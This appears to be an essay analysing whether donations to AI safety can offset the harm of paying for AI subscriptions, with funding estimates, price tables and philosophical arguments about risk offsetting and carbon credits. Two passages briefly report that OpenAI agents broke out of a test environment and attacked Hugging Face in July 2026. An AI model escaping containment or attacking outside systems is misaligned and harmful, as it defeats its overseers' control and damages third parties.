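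The mean cost is less suitable for someone who wants the good she expects to do to equal the harm she expects to cause. Suppose cancelling all the harm is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and the other inputs take their central values. Offsetting a dollar of subscription spending then costs either 1.1 cents or $1.06, with a mean of 54 cents. A donor who gives 54 cents cancels the harm from that dollar about 50 times over in the $1 billion case and half of it in the $100 billion case, an average of about 25 times. A gift of 2.1 cents would cancel the harm twice over in the first case and 2% of it in the second, an average of about once.

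Dickens does not make this calculation, which works as follows. Let S be the companies' total spending, m the extra spending that a dollar of subscription causes, and C the cost of cancelling all the harm. A dollar of subscription causes m/S of the harm, and a dollar of donations cancels 1/C of it. Writing E for an average over all the possibilities:

- Dickens's mean is E[m] × E[C] ÷ S.
- The gift that cancels the harm on average is E[m] ÷ (S × E[1/C]).

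The average of 1/C depends mostly on the cases where safety work is cheap, so the balancing gift is smaller than Dickens's mean unless C is certain. The calculation assumes that S is known, that each dollar of safety funding does as much good as the last, and that neither m nor the total harm depends on C.

The assumption about total harm is doubtful, because AI that is harder to make safe is probably also more dangerous. In the example with two possible costs, the result depends heavily on how much more harm the companies do in the expensive case:

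| Harm in the expensive case, compared with the cheap case | Gift per dollar that cancels the harm on average |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.1 cents |
| 10 times as much | 11 cents |
| 100 times as much | 54 cents |

Dickens's mean is correct only in the last row, where harm rises in proportion to the cost of cancelling it and a dollar of safety work does the same amount of good in both cases. That is hard to believe if the harm is a risk of catastrophe. The risk cannot exceed 100%, so if it is already 10% in the cheap case, it can be at most ten times as high in the expensive one. Someone who aims to break even on average should probably give less than 87 cents, and perhaps a lot less.

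### The percentage rule

The commenter who replied to Watts would treat a $20 subscription as though the company had found a $20 bill on the ground. Like others who argue from the funding gap, he would assume that equal percentage increases in safety and AI spending cancel out, so the offset is the subscription price times safety spending divided by AI spending. He doubted that the probability of catastrophe or the wickedness of the companies changed the answer much.

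With Dickens's figures for the two budgets, the rule gives an offset of 11 to 36 cents a year for a $240 subscription. The commenter's $10 is at least 27 times as much, which fits his claim that it would "more than suffice".

Dickens arrives at a larger donation mainly because he expects each additional dollar of safety funding to do less good. He guesses that spending 10 to 100 times as much on safety would cancel all the harm, so a 1% increase in the safety budget would cancel between 0.01% and 0.1% of it. Under the percentage rule, a 1% increase in the safety budget offsets a 1% increase in AI spending.

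The percentage rule has the strange consequence that offsets get cheaper as AI spending grows relative to safety funding. If safety funding fell by 99% and AI spending stayed the same, the price of an offset would also fall by 99%. If AI spending doubled instead, the price would halve. This makes some sense for a small gift, since a dollar probably does more good in a field with little funding. But the reasoning fails when there is almost no safety funding, because there would be no organisations to give to and few trained people to hire. Dickens's method also makes offsets cheaper when safety funding falls, since he bases the cost of cancelling the harm on what the field spends now.

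### How much money AI safety receives

Dickens's estimate of $30 million to $100 million a year now looks much too low. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, is one of these funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
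|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
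| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals overstate what goes to AI safety. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the grants for 2026 that Manifund could identify came to about $530 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, but it had not published a list by November. Using these two sums instead of the estimates would lower the 2026 total to about $1.26 billion. Some money is also counted twice, because the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient, also pays for part of the SFF and Lightcone rounds. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts about $29 million of that fund's $34.33 million under AI.

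The estimates also change between editions. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from the summer of 2026, estimated Longview's total for the year at $350 million by doubling what it had moved in six months. It estimated SFF's total at $30 million, less than half of what SFF later recommended. The table also leaves out safety research that AI companies pay for themselves and the budgets of government institutes.

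Dickens's central estimate was that $1.7 billion would cancel all the harm, and funders expect to give about that much in 2026. Yet safety funding has clearly not cancelled the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The growth of AI spending far beyond $66 billion and the time money takes to have an effect could be part of the reason, but the simplest explanation is that his estimate was too low.

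They also make it less plausible that many small donations could transform the field. Increasing a $1.85 billion total by 1% would take about 77,000 people giving $240 a year, not the few thousand Dickens's estimate implied.

### Whether the field lacks money or people

In the 2023 debate under Ladish's post, TheoC doubted offsets because he thought extra money for AI companies would shorten the time available by more than extra money for alignment would speed up solutions. He rejected the 1:1 ratio in particular. Ben Garfinkel said that GovAI was short of money and expected the shortage to prevent hires and new programmes, but he was speaking only for his own organisation. Both could be right, because an organisation with a good plan can run out of money in a field that has too few such organisations.

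Later evidence shows that more money does lead to more work. FAR.AI, a safety research group, won over $30 million in commitments from large funders in 2025 and said the money would let it expand significantly, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but after Moskovitz joined as a second funder, its evaluators recommended $63 million for 114 organisations. One of the round's three tracks received $31 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund run by Oliver Habryka, planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. Unless the evaluators lowered their standards a great deal, many projects were waiting for money.

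The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of its more than 100 applicants in its first round. This is the clearest sign of unmet demand, but the fund could have rejected the others either because it was short of money or because most of the proposals were weak.

Other evidence suggests a shortage of people. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient is presumably having trouble finding people to take that much money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that government AI safety institutes in the US and UK struggle to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A commenter on *Reasons to sell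 frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that money is less of a bottleneck than good thinking and the ability to coordinate people around the right goals.

The time donations take to have an effect may explain much of the disagreement. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues that an organisation needs years to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn credibility outside. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigating what the agents had done. Donors could not have funded that investigation in July 2026 if Redwood had not already existed. Donations made now may therefore do little to reduce the danger from this year's models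 and more to reduce the danger from models several years away. This suits offsetting fairly well, since a subscription probably affects the danger after a similar delay.

### How large donors affect a small gift

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026. If it would cover whatever a charity can't raise elsewhere, a $240 gift to that charity saves Coefficient $240 to spend on something else. Some of that money might still go to AI safety, but about half of the $2 billion Coefficient is giving away in 2026 goes to global health, according to TNW, so the gift could indirectly fund work such as providing malaria nets.

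Large donors can also make small gifts count for more. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders matched it, so each dollar they gave, up to that sum, could bring in one of his. FAR.AI's donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, says only that even a small gift sends a powerful signal to its partners. It also invites donors to discuss what their money would achieve that might not happen otherwise, which is the right question for an offsetter. FAR.AI has more than $30 million in commitments from institutions, so a $240 gift may achieve little that would not happen anyway.

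Small donors probably do the most good by funding work that large donors hesitate to fund. The company that runs SFF's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, which may rule out some campaigners. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns that Anthropic's employees could come to shape the funding of groups meant to oversee their employer. They could do so without agreeing on everything, because they share colleagues, information, advisers and an interest in the company's success. Astralis tries to avoid this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. A customer's donation has a little of the same independence, and Dickens accepts that a donor's dollars may do more good than the average dollar spent on AI safety.

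Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* also describes an argument by Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that donations are worth more before the wealth from Anthropic's listing arrives. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, he imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Moving the second $100,000 forward adds 9% to this year's budget and takes only 1% from next year's. Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven months before the median date on the prediction market Kaufman cited, so the period when donations are worth more may be ending.

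How much money AI safety will receive is still a guess. The forecast *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates $6.84 billion a year for strictly defined AI safety work, with a jump in available money in 2028. All of it comes from two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. TNW points out that if AI shares fell, the money for scrutinising AI companies would fall too. A small donor's gift would then be a larger part of the safety budget, while investors would also be less willing to fund the companies.

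### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more useful, and so may speed up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. People still disagree about how much difference the researchers' work made, since others might soon have found something similar.

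If $1.7 billion of safety work cancels the harm of $66 billion of AI spending, as Dickens's figures suggest, then $1 cancels the harm of about $38. A donation would backfire only if each dollar sped up AI more than $38 spent by the companies. That seems unlikely for most research, but one useful discovery could have that effect. A $5 million project that led investors to put an extra $1 billion into AI companies would add $200 of investment for every dollar it cost.

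Donors can reduce this danger by choosing what to support. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funds safety research, but its wider AI programme focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on making AI more capable. Dickens puts AI policy and advocacy first in his own giving. Lobbying for regulation can fail or provoke a backlash, but it doesn't produce techniques that companies can use to build better models.

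In a draft of his post, Dickens considered the idea of paying a company because it does safety research itself. He then decided this was wrong, because the payment speeds up AI and there is no strong reason to think that more revenue leads to more spending on alignment overall. A checkbox that directs a customer's money to safety research raises the same doubt, since a company could honour it and still spend less of its other revenue on safety.

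### Prices with late-2026 figures

Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $154 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. If that is half of the industry's spending, as Dickens assumed for the companies he listed, the industry spends roughly $300 billion a year. Based on the earlier estimates of direct spending and fundraising, a $240 annual subscription might cause about $430 of spending, or $1.80 per subscription dollar. If cancelling the harm costs 10 to 100 times the current $1.85 billion of safety funding, the geometric mean of that range is $58.5 billion. Dickens's method then gives a donation of 1.8 × 58.5 ÷ 300, or about 35 cents per subscription dollar.

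The percentage rule needs only the two budgets. Safety funding is about 0.6% of AI spending, so the offset costs 0.6 cents per dollar.

| Rule | Per dollar | $20 a month | $200 a month | Firm spending $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage rule | 0.6 cents | $1.50 a year | $15 a year | $6,200 a year |
| Dickens, at 10 times current safety funding | 11 cents | $27 | $270 | $111,000 |
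| Dickens, central value | 35 cents | $84 | $840 | $350,000 |
| Dickens, at 100 times current safety funding | $1.11 | $266 | $2,660 | $1.1 million |
| 1:1 | $1 | $240 | $2,400 | $1 million |

Dickens's central price is now about twenty times what it was with his own figures, mainly because the estimate of current safety funding, which he multiplies to get the cost of cancelling the harm, is much larger. It is odd for an offset to become more expensive because other people gave more to safety. If the cost of cancelling the harm had stayed at $1.7 billion, the price would be only 1 cent per dollar. But this year's funding would then already be enough to cancel all the harm, which is hard to believe.

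Several corrections would lower the 35 cents. If other customers would replace three-quarters of the subscriber's money, the offset costs about 9 cents. Using the documented $1.26 billion for safety funding lowers the 35 cents to 24 cents.

Offsetting costs more if donations also speed up AI or replace money that a large donor would have given. At the central value, $1 of safety work cancels the harm of only about $5 of AI spending. If each donated dollar also sped up AI as much as $1 of company spending does, the price would rise to 44 cents, and at $4 of company spending it would rise to $1.60. If Coefficient would have paid for half of what a donor supports and moves the money it saves outside AI safety, the donor has to give twice as much.

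The $200 column is the least reliable for individuals, because the heaviest users of that plan probably lose the company money. The $840 figure better fits someone who pays for the large plan but uses it lightly. For a firm that pays by the token, three-quarters replacement would cut the central price to about $88,000.

Donors can no longer follow the commenter's advice exactly, because the Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing. The Transformative AI Fund has taken its place and accepts donations, as does Manifund. The larger funds have minimums that suit only firms and rich donors. Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks that donors think there is some real chance they will distribute $50,000.

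A firm giving $350,000 could meet both, but it could not treat its gift as a scaled-up version of the $84. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away only $1.2 million in all of 2025. A $350,000 gift to a fund that small might pay for several good projects that nobody else would support, or it might go to weaker applications that the fund would otherwise have turned down.

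## Whether the donation protects the people the payment puts at risk

A donation can remove as much danger as a payment adds and still leave some people worse off, because it may protect people the payment never endangered, as Marvin the arsonist's gift did. Some philosophers think an offset avoids this problem if it returns each person's risk to what it was before the payment, because then nobody can complain of having been put at risk.

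In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2021), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity defend a version of this view. They look at each person's prospect, meaning the possible outcomes, how much harm each involves and how probable each is. An action that changes nobody's prospect imposes no risk. Suppose everybody has a numbered ball in a bag, and the person whose ball is drawn will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, you probably change who gets hurt, but everybody's chance stays the same. Barry and Cullity think that emitting carbon and then removing enough of it from the air is like shaking the bag.

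The relevant probabilities are those supported by evidence a person ought to know about. Firing a gun in a crowded street is reckless, even if an expert who knew the exact angle could have predicted that the bullet would miss.

### The boating cases

Barry and Cullity test the view with an example in which motor boats from an upstream town discharge a toxin into a river, and people downstream drink the water. One trip, taken only for fun, releases 100 units, enough to cause one expected death from cancer. In the table, the river already holds 1,000 units.

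| What the boater does | Toxin afterwards | What Barry and Cullity compare it with | Extra toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes boating and runs an extractor that removes 100 units | 1,000 | 1,000, if the boater had done neither | 0 |
| Accepts money from the people downstream to remove 100 units, does so, then goes boating | 1,000 | 900, if the boater had done the job and not gone boating | 100 |
| Pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel his trip, then goes boating | 1,100 | 1,000, if neither of them had gone | 100 |
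| Goes boating on one river and removes 100 units from another | 1,100 and 900 | 1,000 in each river | 100 in the first river |

Barry and Cullity accept only the boater who runs the extractor at his own expense. They call the comparison in that row the Standard Baseline, the risk people would face if the boater had done nothing.

The hired boater passes that test, because the river ends up as it began. But he already owed the extraction to the people downstream, so it can't also offset his trip. The Moralized Baseline deals with this by including in the baseline whatever the person was already obliged to do.

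Paying Ned not to take his trip also passes the Standard Baseline, since he would otherwise have released 100 units. Barry and Cullity still think it is wrong for the boater to take Ned's place. Their Attributional Baseline therefore leaves out the trip Ned would have taken, so nobody gets credit for preventing someone else's risky act.

Barry and Cullity need no new baseline to explain why the offset fails in the case of the two rivers, because they consider the people on each river separately. The boater makes people on one river more likely to fall ill and people on the other less likely to, and it is hard to see how he could justify himself to the first group by pointing to the second.

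### Taking danger back or paying others not to add it

Barry and Cullity distinguish sequestering, which is removing the danger you have released, from forestalling, which is paying someone else not to release theirs. A passenger who pays for trees to absorb her carbon is sequestering. If she pays for cleaner cooking stoves so that other people emit less, she is forestalling. They think sequestering can make a risky act permissible but forestalling generally can't.

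Brian Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees with Barry and Cullity about Ned if nobody has an extractor. Nobody may go boating in that case, and Ned's bad intentions shouldn't give the boater a permission he would otherwise lack. But suppose the boater could run an extractor for $100, and Ned would also take $100 to stay at home. Barry and Cullity would let the boater go if he ran the extractor, but if he paid Ned instead, they would condemn him as much as if extractors didn't exist. Berkey finds this implausible, because the boater had a permissible way to make the trip and would save no money by paying Ned. He says paying Ned might still be wrong, but much less seriously.

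His stronger objection supposes that Ned would accept $50. A boater who pays Ned and keeps the other $50 is profiting from Ned's readiness to do wrong, which Berkey thinks is worse than paying him the full $100. But the boater could also spend the remaining $50 on extracting 50 units:

- If he only extracts, he and Ned both go boating, and the river ends up with 1,100 units.
- If he pays Ned and extracts 50 units, it ends up with 1,050.

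The people downstream would choose 1,050, and the boater pays $100 under either plan. Yet Barry and Cullity's test permits the first plan and forbids the second.

Berkey proposes that a person should spend at least what it would cost to remove the whole risk by sequestering, and use the money in whatever way protects people most. This seems better than the original test, which favors the dirtier river even though it is supposed to protect the people downstream. But it makes the boater's permission depend on whether anybody sells an extractor, which is rather odd.

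### Whether offsetting still exposes people to risk

For carbon, the view that only risk matters faces an objection from the argument about chaotic weather that John and colleagues use to deny that carbon offsets prevent harm. They take it from the philosopher John Broome, who had earlier defended offsets. He argues that if you go for a joyride on Sunday, the weather in fifty years will be entirely different from what it would have been, and different people will die of cholera. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in the broad pattern of the weather double in about three days, while errors about individual clouds can double within hours. Emitting carbon and offsetting it makes a small change that can grow in the same way. John and colleagues count a filter on your own factory's chimney as preventing harm, but few individuals can buy offsets like that.

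The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects to carbon offsets on grounds of justice. We owe duties of justice to particular people, and somebody who emits and offsets will probably harm a person who would otherwise have been safe. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that this runs together two claims:

- My actions make it likely that somebody or other will suffer a harm they would have escaped.
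- There is some person whose chance of harm my actions have raised.

The first claim is true of nearly everything we do. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes many drivers' journeys, and so probably changes who later has an accident. The second claim is what we object to in reckless people, and it is true of Greg but not of somebody who removes enough carbon at the right times.

Stefánsson had already considered the similar example of going for a walk, and answered that we should be more confident that emitting and offsetting harms somebody than that walking does. But Barry and Cullity point out that if there are a hundred balls in the bag, shaking it has a 99% chance of changing who is harmed.

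Stefánsson and Mac Willners then proposed a lottery with two bags, in a description quoted by Luke Elson (2024) in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*. Both bags hold the same balls, most standing for people and some blank. Anyone drawn from the harm bag suffers, and anyone drawn from the benefit bag gains. Drawing from both leaves total expected harm unchanged, but Stefánsson and Willners see a strong moral reason not to draw, because the person harmed will almost never be the person who benefits. Barry and Cullity (2023), in *Another Shake of the Bag*, answered that this misses the point of their own lottery, which was to separate changing who is harmed from worsening anyone's prospects.

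Elson accepts the two bags as a model of offsetting but sees nothing unjust in drawing from both. He argues that everyone could reasonably agree to the draw, because everyone is in both bags and nobody's risk goes up. Someone who knew she would be the victim could reasonably refuse, but the weather is too chaotic for anyone to know. He imagines a full classroom where one of the air-conditioning units is about to explode. The teacher wrongs a student, William, if he knowingly moves him under that unit, but wrongs nobody by shuffling the seats without knowing which unit it is.

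Elson also argues that there is no natural distribution of storms for us to leave alone, since every trip to the supermarket changes it. A published reply, *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, defends not emitting as the default, which could give even someone who plans to offset a reason not to emit.

A plane emits its carbon next week, but a tree planted to offset it absorbs that carbon over the next century, which shifts risk from people alive later to people alive soon. Elson concedes that this could make an offset unjust by his own standard. Barry and Cullity think the effect is small. They start from Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If offsets work a year late on average, and carbon stays in the air for more than a thousand years, that loss falls to about four hours. They calculate that fifty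 years of driving in the United States takes far more, about 80 hours of life, from pedestrians aged 19 and under.

### The mercenary

John and colleagues think that restoring everyone's risk to its original level isn't enough. In their example, a repressive government pays a mercenary, Carolina, to kill civilians. She fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will fall on a crowd about thirty seconds later. Then she changes her mind and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't tell who will pick it up, but from her point of view it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. The bullets kill people when they land, and Carolina has plainly acted wrongly. John and colleagues say this would be equally clear with ten billion people in the crowd and bullets that took complicated paths. They argue that carbon offsetting has the same structure, so any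 principled theory that condemns Carolina must also condemn the passenger who offsets.

One possible reply is that Carolina fires in order to kill, while no passenger intends to kill anyone. Barry and Cullity claim only that a person who restores everyone's prospects has not wronged anyone by imposing risk, so they could condemn Carolina for her intention without condemning the passenger.

Thomas Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, doesn't discuss Carolina, but he draws a distinction that would explain the verdict without relying on intentions. A gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk from 4 in 8 to 4 in 6. She then steals a bullet, which lowers it to 3 in 6, the same as at the start. If Ben dies, Byrne thinks the gunman killed him and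 Annie didn't wrong him. But if Annie fires into the air and her bullet lands on Ben, she has killed him, even if she stopped four other people from firing.

A person can offset raising the risk that somebody will die, but not killing them. Carolina killed people, while the passenger only raised the risk of floods, because there is no fact about whether a particular flood would have happened if the passenger had stayed at home.

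Byrne's account creates a problem for Barry and Cullity, because he thinks a boater who runs an extractor still wrongs anyone who swallows toxin from his boat. He also thinks an offset must reduce the same kind of danger, and must do so before that danger reaches its critical point. For example, stealing bullets from one gunman in the morning doesn't excuse increasing the danger to Ben from another gunman in the afternoon. Byrne admits he can't say exactly when raising a risk becomes killing, but he suspects it depends on whether the person created the danger or added to an existing one.

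### Applying the tests to an AI subscription

None of these philosophers discusses AI subscriptions, so applying their tests to one is an extrapolation that they might not accept.

If the feared AI catastrophe would kill everyone, then a subscription endangers everyone and a gift that makes the catastrophe less likely protects everyone. Foerster writes in a note on carbon offsetting that a meat eater's gift to an animal charity benefits different animals from the ones she eats, which puts her in Greg's position. A subscriber is better placed than the meat eater, and even than a passenger who offsets carbon emissions, because storms strike some people and miss others. In Stefánsson and Willners's lottery, the harm ball and the benefit ball would both carry everyone's name.

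This still doesn't prevent the harm in the way John and colleagues require. Suppose that a payment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, and a gift has the same chance of averting one. Together they leave everyone's prospects where they were, but if the payment did cause a catastrophe, the gift would almost certainly have made no difference. And if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, who died would depend partly on chance, so the argument about chaotic weather would apply again.

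The donor must also decide what kind of work to fund. Technical safety research is the closest thing to running an extractor, because it reduces the danger from all AI systems, including any extra danger she paid for. Paying to stop a rival company's project is like buying off Ned. A subscriber who speeds up OpenAI and takes credit for slowing xAI would fail the Attributional Baseline. Campaigning for a general pause falls somewhere between the two, since it would slow the rivals but also undo some of what her own money did.

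The analogy is loose, though, because a subscriber only buys fuel for a company that drives the boat. Safety research also protects people only if AI companies use it, so part of its benefit is that others impose less risk. On a strict reading of the Attributional Baseline, she might get credit for almost no gift to AI safety. That seems too harsh, because her payment also endangers people only through what those companies do.

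Berkey's rule is easier to use. Suppose that cancelling the danger of a $20 subscription would take $84 a year of research or $30 a year of campaigning. Barry and Cullity would want the subscriber to give the $84 to research. Berkey would want her to spend the $84 on whatever reduces the danger most. If that is campaigning, she would remove 2.8 times as much danger as she added. But if no amount of research could make AI safer, then by Berkey's reasoning a gift to campaigners wouldn't entitle anybody to subscribe, which is awkward for donors who prefer campaigns because they have given up on research.

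Berkey also thinks that people who offset luxury emissions should pay much more than the going rate. Offsets are cheap largely because most people don't buy them, which leaves the cheapest projects available, and an offsetter shouldn't gain from other people's failure to do their part. The same is probably true of AI safety donations. If the roughly 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT each gave $84 a year, safety work would receive $8.4 billion, more than four times what funders expect to give in 2026, and the best opportunities would soon run out. On Berkey's view, a subscriber who believes that paying without an offset is wrong should give what an offset would cost if every subscriber bought one.

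Byrne would probably group a subscriber with the passenger rather than with Carolina, because the subscriber adds slightly to an existing danger that many other people have to act on. He is also more permissive than Barry and Cullity about paying others to stop. In a speculative example, he lets a shopper offset buying a chicken by paying another customer $10 to have pasta instead.

The table assumes that each gift is large enough and works.

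| Gift | Barry and Cullity | Berkey | Byrne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money for technical safety research | Counts | Counts, unless the money could protect people better elsewhere | Counts, if it works in time |
| Extra money to stop a rival company | Doesn't count | Counts, if she spends at least what research would cost and nothing else would protect people better | Counts, if it works in time |
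| Money she had already pledged | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Not discussed |
| Extra money for malaria nets | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### Which donations are additional

A subscriber who has promised a tenth of her income to AI safety, and counts $240 of it as her offset, is like the boater whom the people downstream hired, because she already owed that money. If she believes that anyone who can easily afford it has a duty to help prevent a catastrophe, only what she gives beyond that duty counts as an offset.

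A donation that she doesn't owe but would have made anyway is harder to judge. Barry and Cullity's stated baselines compare paying and giving with doing neither, so a habitual donor who has promised nothing seems to pass. But if she subscribes and gives the same amount as last year, her subscription puts everyone in slightly more danger. Only an additional donation, such as Dickens's extra $240 a year, prevents that.

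The effect of a donation also depends on what would have happened without it. Elson imagines paying for a tree in Wales that a new government would have planted two months later, so his money buys only two months of extra growth. A subscriber's donation may achieve about as little if a large foundation would otherwise have funded the organisation in full.

Elson thinks critics hold offsets to a higher standard than cuts in consumption. If he leaves his car at home today, he will probably burn the same petrol next week. The effect of cancelling a subscription is similarly uncertain, because the company may sell the capacity to another customer. Neither someone who cancels nor someone who donates can prove that they made a difference.

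### Earlier catastrophe and lost jobs

Timing matters more for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity could treat a year's delay as unimportant because carbon causes harm over more than a thousand years, but people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades. If a subscription raises the risk in 2029 and the gift lowers it in 2040, an 85-year-old woman bears the extra risk and will probably not live to benefit. The gap may be shorter, since the payment and the gift probably both take years to have an effect.

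A gift can also make a catastrophe less likely without delaying it. By the rough estimate given earlier, a year of a $20-a-month subscription brings powerful AI forward by 0.16 seconds. If there is a 10% chance that powerful AI kills everyone when it arrives, each person alive loses about a sixtieth of a second of expected life, or about four years in total across 8 billion people. The estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, and if AI goes well, its benefits arrive earlier too. But four years is much more than the four hours that Barry and Cullity were prepared to overlook.

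Michael Deigan's *Offsetting Harm* (2021) proposes a stricter rule, that your net contribution to any aspect of a harm must not be positive. In his example, someone is about to receive an electric shock whose strength depends on how much weight is on a scale. A bystander may add a one-pound weight if she takes another one off, even though the weight she added still contributes to the pain. But if a second scale controls how long the shock lasts, she may not make the shock longer but milder by moving weights between the scales without the victim's consent, even if it is no worse overall. Deigan is writing about how bad a harm is, not how likely it is, so applying the rule to AI is a stretch. If it does apply, a subscriber can't make up for bringing a catastrophe forward by making it less likely. Her donation would also have to delay it by as much as her payment hastened it, which favours campaigns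 for a pause over technical research.

The rule is also hard to apply to job losses. Faster AI progress might put a translator out of work sooner, and research on keeping AI systems under human control does nothing to prevent that. Deigan holds that reducing one harm never offsets an increase in a different one. Barry and Cullity consider a person's whole prospect, so they could perhaps allow a gift that lowered the translator's risk of death by enough to outweigh the greater risk to her job, though she might reasonably disagree. A second gift, to a retraining charity, would probably help other translators and leave the subscriber in Greg's position. A successful campaign to slow AI down would help with both the risk of death and the risk to jobs.

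A partial offset may still be worth choosing over a better charity. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022), a reply to Stefánsson, argues that we have a stronger moral reason to offset than to give to charities that do more good, because removing some of the risks we impose on particular people meets some of the duties we owe them. On this argument, someone who can do nothing for the translator would still have a reason to fund AI safety rather than malaria nets.

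### If the donation doesn't work as hoped

Some of these conclusions hold no matter how well the gift works. Money that a subscriber already owed doesn't count as an offset even if it pays for a breakthrough, and John and colleagues would still say she had not prevented the harm her payment might do. But whether Barry and Cullity would permit the payment depends entirely on the gift's expected effect.

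A donation doesn't have to be certain to work to offset the risk from a payment. If the payment adds one in a trillion to each person's risk, a donation with a one-in-ten chance of removing ten in a trillion returns each person's overall risk to what it was. But the evidence has to support those odds. Elson says that irrationally believing your emissions harm nobody doesn't excuse you, and the same must be true of irrationally believing that $1 a month to a safety charity is enough.

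The evidence on AI is thin, and estimates of the right gift for a $20-a-month subscription ran from $1.50 to $266 a year. Giving more is a sensible precaution against having guessed too low. But if the gift funds research that does more harm by speeding up AI than good by protecting people, a larger gift does more damage.

Barry and Cullity leave open whether someone whose offset works should still have chosen a safer activity. Somebody who wants to do something risky for fun has three options: do it and offset the risk, do it and give the money to a better cause, or have fun some other way and give away what she saves. They think the second is hard to justify, because it ignores the risk. But a person who offsets still has to explain why she didn't choose the third. That is easy for a researcher who needs the model for her work, but harder for somebody who uses it to write limericks and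 doesn't know whether her gift does any good.

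## What offsetting flights and meat has shown in practice

People have bought carbon offsets since about 2000. Each carbon credit is supposed to mean that a project has kept a tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, out of the atmosphere, and buyers use it to cancel a tonne of their own emissions. Most of the credits researchers have examined kept out far less than a tonne. Offsets for meat are newer, and animal campaigners still disagree about whether to promote them.

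### How much of the carbon reduction was real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with a credible control group, such as similar land or households outside the projects. Probst and colleagues divided the reductions the studies found by the reductions the developers had claimed. The assessment covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued so far. About 812 million of the credits assessed probably did not correspond to any real reduction.

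| Type of project | Share of the claimed reduction that was real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Protecting forests from clearance | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Giving households efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind farms in China | No significant reduction |
| Changing how American forests are logged | No significant reduction |

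Probst and colleagues count "no significant reduction" as zero, which may slightly understate the real reductions. Their cookstove figure may be too high, because the main study behind it did not examine whether households would have got better stoves anyway.

The American forests fell short because the rules often set the baseline, the level of carbon that a project has to beat, at the average for that type of forest in the region. Owners enrolled land that they had logged less than average for decades, and earned credits for carrying on as before. A donor who relabels her usual gift to AI safety as an offset is likewise taking credit for something she would have done anyway.

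Wind farms earn most of their money from selling electricity, so income from carbon credits rarely affects whether developers build them. A small donation to a well-funded AI safety group may likewise have little effect on how much work the group does.

A cookstove project can fail even when it delivers the stoves the buyer paid for. In a randomised trial in India, 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove, and the researchers found no significant difference in firewood use between these households and the rest. Four in ten households with a new stove kept using their old one, and some may have cooked bigger meals.

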